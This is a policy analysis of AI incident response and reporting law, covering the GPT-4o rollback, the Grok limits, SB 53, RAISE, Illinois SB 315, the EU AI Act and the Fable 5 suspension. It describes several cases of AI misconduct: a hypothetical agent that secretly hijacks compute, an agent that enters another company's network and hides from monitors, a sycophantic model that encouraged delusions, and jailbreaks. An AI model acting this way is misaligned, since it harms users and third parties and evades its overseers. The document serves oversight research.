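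One of their invented scenarios shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. To get more computing power, an AI agent secretly hijacks other customers' requests, making 15% of the model's answers irrelevant. The developer has set the model to shut down automatically for most users when 3% of answers receive complaints. But people read only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers, since software handles the rest. Even if readers complain about every one they see, only 1.5% of all answers draw complaints, and the shutdown doesn't start until the true failure rate has doubled to 30%. Customers on the approved list keep their access after the shutdown and keep getting bad answers. At five in the morning, with the chief executive and the head of security asleep, the team leader on duty uses the authority the plan gives her position to shut the model down completely.

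All of this requires the developer to control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about partner companies that hold copies of the weights, and to require those partners by contract to carry out restrictions too. They also say cloud hosts can help trace a harmful model to whoever is running it and switch it off.

They acknowledge several limits. A developer can't restrict a stolen copy of its model. Monitoring produces so many alerts that staff may begin to ignore them, and a patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over months so that none stands out. Some failures happen too fast for people to stop, as when faulty trading software lost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. A slow loss of jobs in an important industry, by contrast, may be too gradual to look like an incident.

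The plan is weakest on how to return a model to service. O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, but they don't define that bar, and they list the requirements for bringing a model back among their unanswered questions. The Italian authority had been far more specific about a much smaller danger.

Developers have since adopted much of the toolkit. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report on accounts they have closed for misuse, and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to stop the model from helping with biological and similar weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. These promises deal mostly with whether to release a model, and less with what to do about one that people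 already use. The worry about competitors was also justified, since OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Proposals for reporting to governments

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to alert governments and each other, but did not specify exactly what they should share. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed an answer in 2024. Under their scheme, only governments would receive details of how a developer builds its models, such as the training data and computing power. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards.

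Kolt and colleagues expected developers to hesitate, because a report might reveal trade secrets, damage their reputation or end up in a lawsuit. They suggested several remedies:

- **Reciprocity:** only developers that contribute reports receive them.
- **Anonymity:** competitors and experts don't learn which developer sent a report, but governments do.
- **A deposit:** each developer pays in advance and gets the money back in stages if it takes part in good faith.
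- **Safe harbour:** if reporting becomes a legal duty, the law protects companies from liability that arises from their reports, and punishes false ones.

Reciprocity gives large developers a reason to join, but a small company that has nothing to report, or has never heard of the scheme, won't get the warnings. Anonymity may not work well either. There are only a few leading developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess the source from the tests in a report. They also note that a duty to disclose test results could make companies test less, a problem that a safe harbour only partly solves.

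Others have argued that voluntary reporting isn't enough. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends mandatory reporting of certain incidents to an independent body. In December 2025 The Future Society called for a national database in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Both proposals need a definition of which incidents count.

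Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025), a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found someone getting that help, it would have to tell a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after the discovery, even if the attack failed.

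The agency would coordinate any emergency response. Afterwards it could demand the evidence it needs to find the cause, including some access to the model's inner workings, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. The NTSB has something like the first of these powers but not the second.

Ortega illustrates the scheme with an invented attack in which someone uses a model to write convincing fake emails to grid employees. The developer had claimed in its safety case that the model's safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, so the event counts as an incident. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days later, with the danger over, investigators study the attacker's conversations with the model, find the jailbreak and work out which parts of the prompt made it succeed. They turn it into a new set of tests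 that every developer must run before releasing a model.

Ortega prefers his definition to the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm, because staff in a hurry may not be able to judge what is plausible. He acknowledges that his own has a loophole, since a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. To close it, he proposes that the agency check each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens that claim is about as hard as deciding whether it could plausibly lead to harm, so his proposal brings back much of the vagueness he wanted to avoid. Specific claims would still help wherever developers had made them.

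The 24 hours also start only when the developer discovers the event, and the proposal doesn't specify how hard the developer has to look. It doesn't address models with published weights, models that a company uses only internally, or whether the agency would have enough technical staff.

### OpenAI takes back an update, April 2025

The first large test of how a developer behaves without such rules came a month after Ortega's paper. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users of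 the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called the explanation "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, was far more detailed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

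The second explanation also covered the testing. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because people tend to like being flattered, so a more flattering model would get a better result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future releases, even if the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

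Willison (2025) was delighted with the new account and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The account gave other developers a useful warning that user approval is a poor test of safety. It contained no estimate of how many people had been harmed.

### Limits on Grok's image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, would edit photographs of real people on request to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the people were women who had not agreed to it, and some were children.

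Regulators in several countries demanded explanations in the first days of January. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered them free. X argued that it could hold paying users to account more easily. The British government replied that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Both points have some force, but the restriction left the dangerous feature unchanged and did not help victims whose abusers had subscriptions.

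Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, with conditions.

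The second set of limits targeted the right problem but didn't fully solve it. Reuters journalists who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images of colleagues, even after telling it that the people in the photographs didn't consent.

### Speed, candour and outside review

OpenAI began to reverse its GPT-4o update after three days. X took about two weeks to impose its first limit and five more days to impose one that addressed the problem. But OpenAI had the easier decision, because it could go back to a version that people had been content with a week earlier, while X had to give up a feature that was attracting attention to its product. The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence about how fast a company would withdraw a profitable model that had no good substitute.

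The Italian authority acted ten days after the data leak, which seems quick for a government. But most of its complaints had applied since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and it did not act on them until the leak. In the Grok case, too, regulators started only after the harm had spread across the network. Regulators in both cases had no way to learn about the problem before the public did.

OpenAI was the most candid in 2025, though it gave a thorough account only after critics complained about an earlier, thin one. X announced what it was changing without explaining why its safeguards had allowed the images, and xAI sent an automatic reply to press questions that read "Legacy Media Lies". Italy's regulator published its order and conditions, so anyone could compare them with what OpenAI had done without relying on the company's goodwill.

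No outside body with access to the evidence checked OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update. The explanation was probably honest, since it was embarrassing, but readers had to rely on the company's account of the test results and its claim that a training signal was the cause. The Italian authority did review OpenAI's changes, but it was deciding whether to lift a restriction it had imposed itself. With Grok, the most useful public check came from journalists, who could only enter requests and look at the responses. They had no access to the logs and didn't know how the safeguards worked.

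## Reporting duties and powers to restrict in the first AI laws, 2024 to 2027

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to a government office, so officials no longer have to learn about them from the news. The state laws let officials read the report and pass it on, while the EU law also lets them examine the model and have it withdrawn.

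### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

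Developers must report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury;
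- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find in a similar form elsewhere.

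Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves copied a model's weights and seemed to be preparing an attack, the law wouldn't require the developer to warn anyone until somebody had been hurt.

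The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can send more information later, but it doesn't have to explain the cause, describe a repair or preserve evidence. Members of the public can send reports too, although the office has to review only those from developers.

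The legislature exempted these reports from California's public records law because it reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but have no duty to warn other developers or likely victims. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with the developers' names removed. Readers may still guess which developer a detailed summary describes, as Kolt and colleagues warned about their own scheme.

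California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

SB 53 also makes some of a company's promises enforceable. Every large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw a model at a certain threshold but kept selling access, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company can still change a promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

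Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are the most promising of the three, because the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. But a developer that monitors its model poorly may have no employee who knows of a violation to report.

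### New York and Illinois copy the definition

New York's legislature passed a much wider bill in 2025. According to National Law Review, it would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use of a model, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also barred companies from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

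Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a compromise that uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and contains no ban on deployment.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. If engineers have the facts on Monday but the company's lawyers don't reach a formal conclusion until Friday, the company may claim that it has until the following Monday to report. The earlier starting date fits the purpose of the rule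 better, but the act doesn't state that it takes priority.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including rules about what developers must disclose after an incident, so it could ask for the cause and the repair without a new law. This power might be more useful than the shorter deadline.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers the same four kinds of incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72-hour period starts only when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. The developer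 must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor reports on whether the developer has followed the act's rules for its framework and published reports. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Because the framework must cover incident response, an auditor could discover that a developer ignored its own response plan. But the audit happens only once a year, and nobody outside the company has to investigate any particular incident.

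These duties begin on different dates:

- **1 January 2027:** incident reporting starts in New York and Illinois.
- **1 January 2028:** Illinois starts requiring frameworks and audits, and New York's office begins its yearly summaries.
- **1 January 2029:** Illinois' first yearly summary is due.

Both states can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, gives these figures for the Illinois act. Both states also require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement, naming its owners and three contact people, to operate a frontier model there. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a power to restrict, but it depends on whether the developer has filed the statement, not on how dangerous the model is.

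If equivalent federal rules on incident reporting are adopted, all three states can let developers follow those instead. Illinois would do so only if the federal rules also required independent audits. None of the acts contains a safe harbour for companies that report early, or anything like the rule that keeps the NTSB's findings out of damages suits. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report only what the form requires.

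### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and uses the term "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, lists the four outcomes that make an AI system's failure count as one, even if the system caused them only indirectly:

- someone dies or suffers serious damage to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious disruption that cannot be reversed;
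- someone breaches duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Some incidents would count in the EU but not in the three states. For example, if a chatbot's advice contributed to one person's suicide, the EU definition would cover it because the advice led indirectly to a death. California's definition wouldn't, because nobody lost control of the model and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. However, the EU definition has no equivalent of California's rule on deceptive models, which can apply before any harm occurs.

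Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

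"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
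| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, and the EU's rules for medical devices set deadlines in a similar order. The likely reason is that an early warning can still limit a disruption that is continuing or spreading. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

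The first report may be incomplete. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer has to explain the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause, so the AI Office should learn much more than its counterpart in California.

The Code is voluntary, although developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025. Meta still had to report serious incidents under Article 55, though it had not committed to the Code's deadlines.

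Article 73 will separately require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of its main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027.

### How the Commission can restrict a model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped an attacker shut down part of a city's water supply, and says that a new filter has solved the problem. The Commission could go through three steps:

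1. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance, such as the tests of the filter. A panel of independent scientists can also ask it to make such a demand.
2. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface, or to the source code.
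3. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If the developer refuses the Commission's request in the last step, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access. The developer can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make legally binding.

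The articles barely specify how strong the evidence must be. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on an evaluation before it can request a mitigation measure. Withdrawing a model is more severe, but Article 93 sets no such test for it and requires only that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would presumably demand good evidence anyway, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law. The vague wording might help the Commission act quickly in an emergency, but it leaves developers unsure what could end their business in Europe.

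The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to decide and no conditions for lifting a restriction. The Italian data-protection authority published such conditions for ChatGPT within two weeks, so their absence from the Act need not matter if the Commission does the same. None of these measures can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### The four laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code |
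|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Same definition as California | Serious incident |
| What starts the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that it occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer learns of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for companies that signed the Code |
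| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Independent review of the incident | Not required | Not required | Not required, though yearly audits start in 2028 | Not required, though the Commission can order an evaluation |
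| Power to restrict a dangerous model | None | None | None | Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish incident reports |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state acts as sharing one template. This makes compliance easier for companies, but it also means an event outside California's definition falls outside the other two.

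### Three events that test the definitions

**A jailbreak with no known harm.** A researcher finds a prompt that makes a model give expert help with a nerve agent. The developer confirms it, and nobody is known to have misused it. None of the state acts requires a report, because no harm has occurred and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The event clearly isn't a serious incident in the EU either. However, companies that signed the Code also promise to update the safety report they give the AI Office when something materially undermines its conclusions. A working weapons jailbreak could do that, though the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. Counting such a jailbreak would bring the Code close to Ortega's proposal that an incident is any event that weakens a safety claim.

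**An agent in another company's system.** An agent that a customer has asked to compare prices might find a password, enter a supplier's network, read some files and leave, without injuring anyone or disrupting the network. In the three states, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A regulator could argue that any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack is a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but it seems more natural to read the definition of catastrophic risk as requiring harm on a catastrophic scale.

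The state acts are most likely to apply through their rule on deception. If the agent had hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, the developer might have to report it even though nobody was hurt. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agent's behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no agent's break-in had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report one.

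The disagreement is sharper in the EU. Fischer and Presta point out that a break-in may produce none of the four outcomes in the Act. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to the AI Office, though it was unclear whether the company had to. If the supplier's files contained personal data, the Commission could also argue that the agent had caused a breach of fundamental-rights duties. Companies that signed the Code have weaker grounds to object, because they promised to report serious breaches within five days.

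None of the four reporting duties requires the developer to tell the supplier, even though the supplier has to change the passwords. Other laws might require it, for instance if the agent took personal data.

**A theft of weights.** Hackers copy a model's weights, and the developer notices the next morning. Under the state acts, the developer has nothing to report until the theft results in death or bodily injury. It may never learn of such harm, because the thieves can run their copy on computers it can't monitor. Losing weights worth more than $1 billion doesn't by itself count as a catastrophic risk, because that definition covers only what a model does. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but those rules don't change what the developer has to report.

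In the EU, a company that signed the Code would have five days to report the theft of a model. For other companies, any deadline depends on whether the Act itself covers theft. The theft could be considered serious harm to property, but one could also argue that it isn't, because the developer still has its own copy intact. New York's 2025 bill would have covered the theft if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased danger.

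### Narrow and wide definitions

One argument for narrow definitions is legal certainty. A company that can be penalised for missing a 72-hour deadline needs to know quickly whether the 72 hours have begun. Death and bodily injury are easier to establish than a "critical failure" of controls, one of the triggers in New York's 2025 bill. Narrow definitions also produce fewer useless reports. New offices with few AI specialists could miss an urgent warning among thousands of reports of minor jailbreaks.

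In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue for wider reporting duties because a developer can see its model give someone help with a weapon but usually can't see what that person does next. If the duty starts only after confirmed harm, the developer may never get the information that would trigger it. Public health authorities solved a similar problem by requiring countries to report certain diseases automatically, so a single case of smallpox must be reported whether or not it has spread.

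They also object that the laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and any one of them might look too minor to report. EU financial rules deal with this by requiring banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause. Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A duty to report this would apply permanently, so Gomez and colleagues suggest requiring a report when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

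Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents. They did not test the existing laws, and based their criticisms of them on reading the definitions. Their own criteria also missed some cases. For example, applying them led to no further action on an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Wider criteria still depend on someone having the right information and recognising it.

The evidence supports adding a few specific reporting triggers more than a general duty to report anything dangerous. The NTSB's list of 12 serious incidents shows that a regulator can require reports before anyone is hurt and still tell companies exactly which incidents to report. For AI, such a list could include a confirmed theft of weights, an agent's uninstructed entry into someone else's system, and a jailbreak that reliably gives expert help with a weapon. Few companies train the largest models,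 so this list should produce far fewer reports than the millions the FDA receives about medical devices. New York may not need a new law to try it, since its office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency.

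## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

In June 2026 the United States had no law specifically for withdrawing a dangerous AI model. When federal officials decided that people could misuse Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks, they used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

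### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, where selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

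Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on two people familiar with Amazon. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

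Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. The source told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

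Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

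Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick's final letter gave three reasons for lifting the controls: Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the commitments required the safeguards to pass a test, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Fable 5 had become safer.

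### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon kept its report private. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions. Most public information about the finding therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a demonstration in which the model found a few simple software flaws, all already known. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is more serious than the first statement suggested, because an attacker needs to know how to exploit a flaw, not only that it exists.

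Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. It says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. These results are central to Anthropic's defence, but the only evidence for them is its own account.

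One outside expert supports much of this account. Anthropic privately showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model was doing ordinary defensive work and that the result wasn't a bypass. She also writes that the researchers had planted some of the flaws, so Anthropic's description of the flaws as already known seems incomplete. Moussouris has built disclosure programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, which makes her a strong witness. But Anthropic chose her, and she could judge only the report, not any other evidence the government had.

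The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, would be a better judge. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion. Even if the summary is accurate, this particular gap could still have been harmful.

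### The government's case

Officials had reason to worry about the jailbreak's consequences. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic considered those abilities too dangerous for general release. If a few researchers could get past part of the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might get much further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

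The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate a problem with Anthropic's newest product.

In his first letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had similar worries before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond an approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for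 emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release.

Officials thought Anthropic was too slow to respond. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and wanted it lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a repair or a pause would have prevented the order. It was reasonable to ask for a short pause while experts checked the finding, and the makers of the drug natalizumab had paused sales on similarly early evidence.

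### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and that weaker models could reproduce it. The company had warned at the release that some jailbreaks would probably succeed, because no developer knows how to prevent all of them. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models.

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. This is probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who published the proof that same month, is a scientist at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Officials could still have demanded safeguards harder to bypass, but they would have needed to specify how much harder.

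Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. The order then came in a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics about the danger.

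Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to request the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A published order would normally have answered at least the last question.

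Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were CAISI's job. The order came a day after Jassy's call, so officials had very little time to test the jailbreak unless they had already been working on it.

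### Critics and the law

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Most had not seen Amazon's report, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Their letter is therefore stronger evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was. CyberScoop reports that even some lawmakers who favour more scrutiny of AI, including Senator Mark Warner, criticised the decision.

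Other critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it. But OpenAI also came under pressure, and later in June it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

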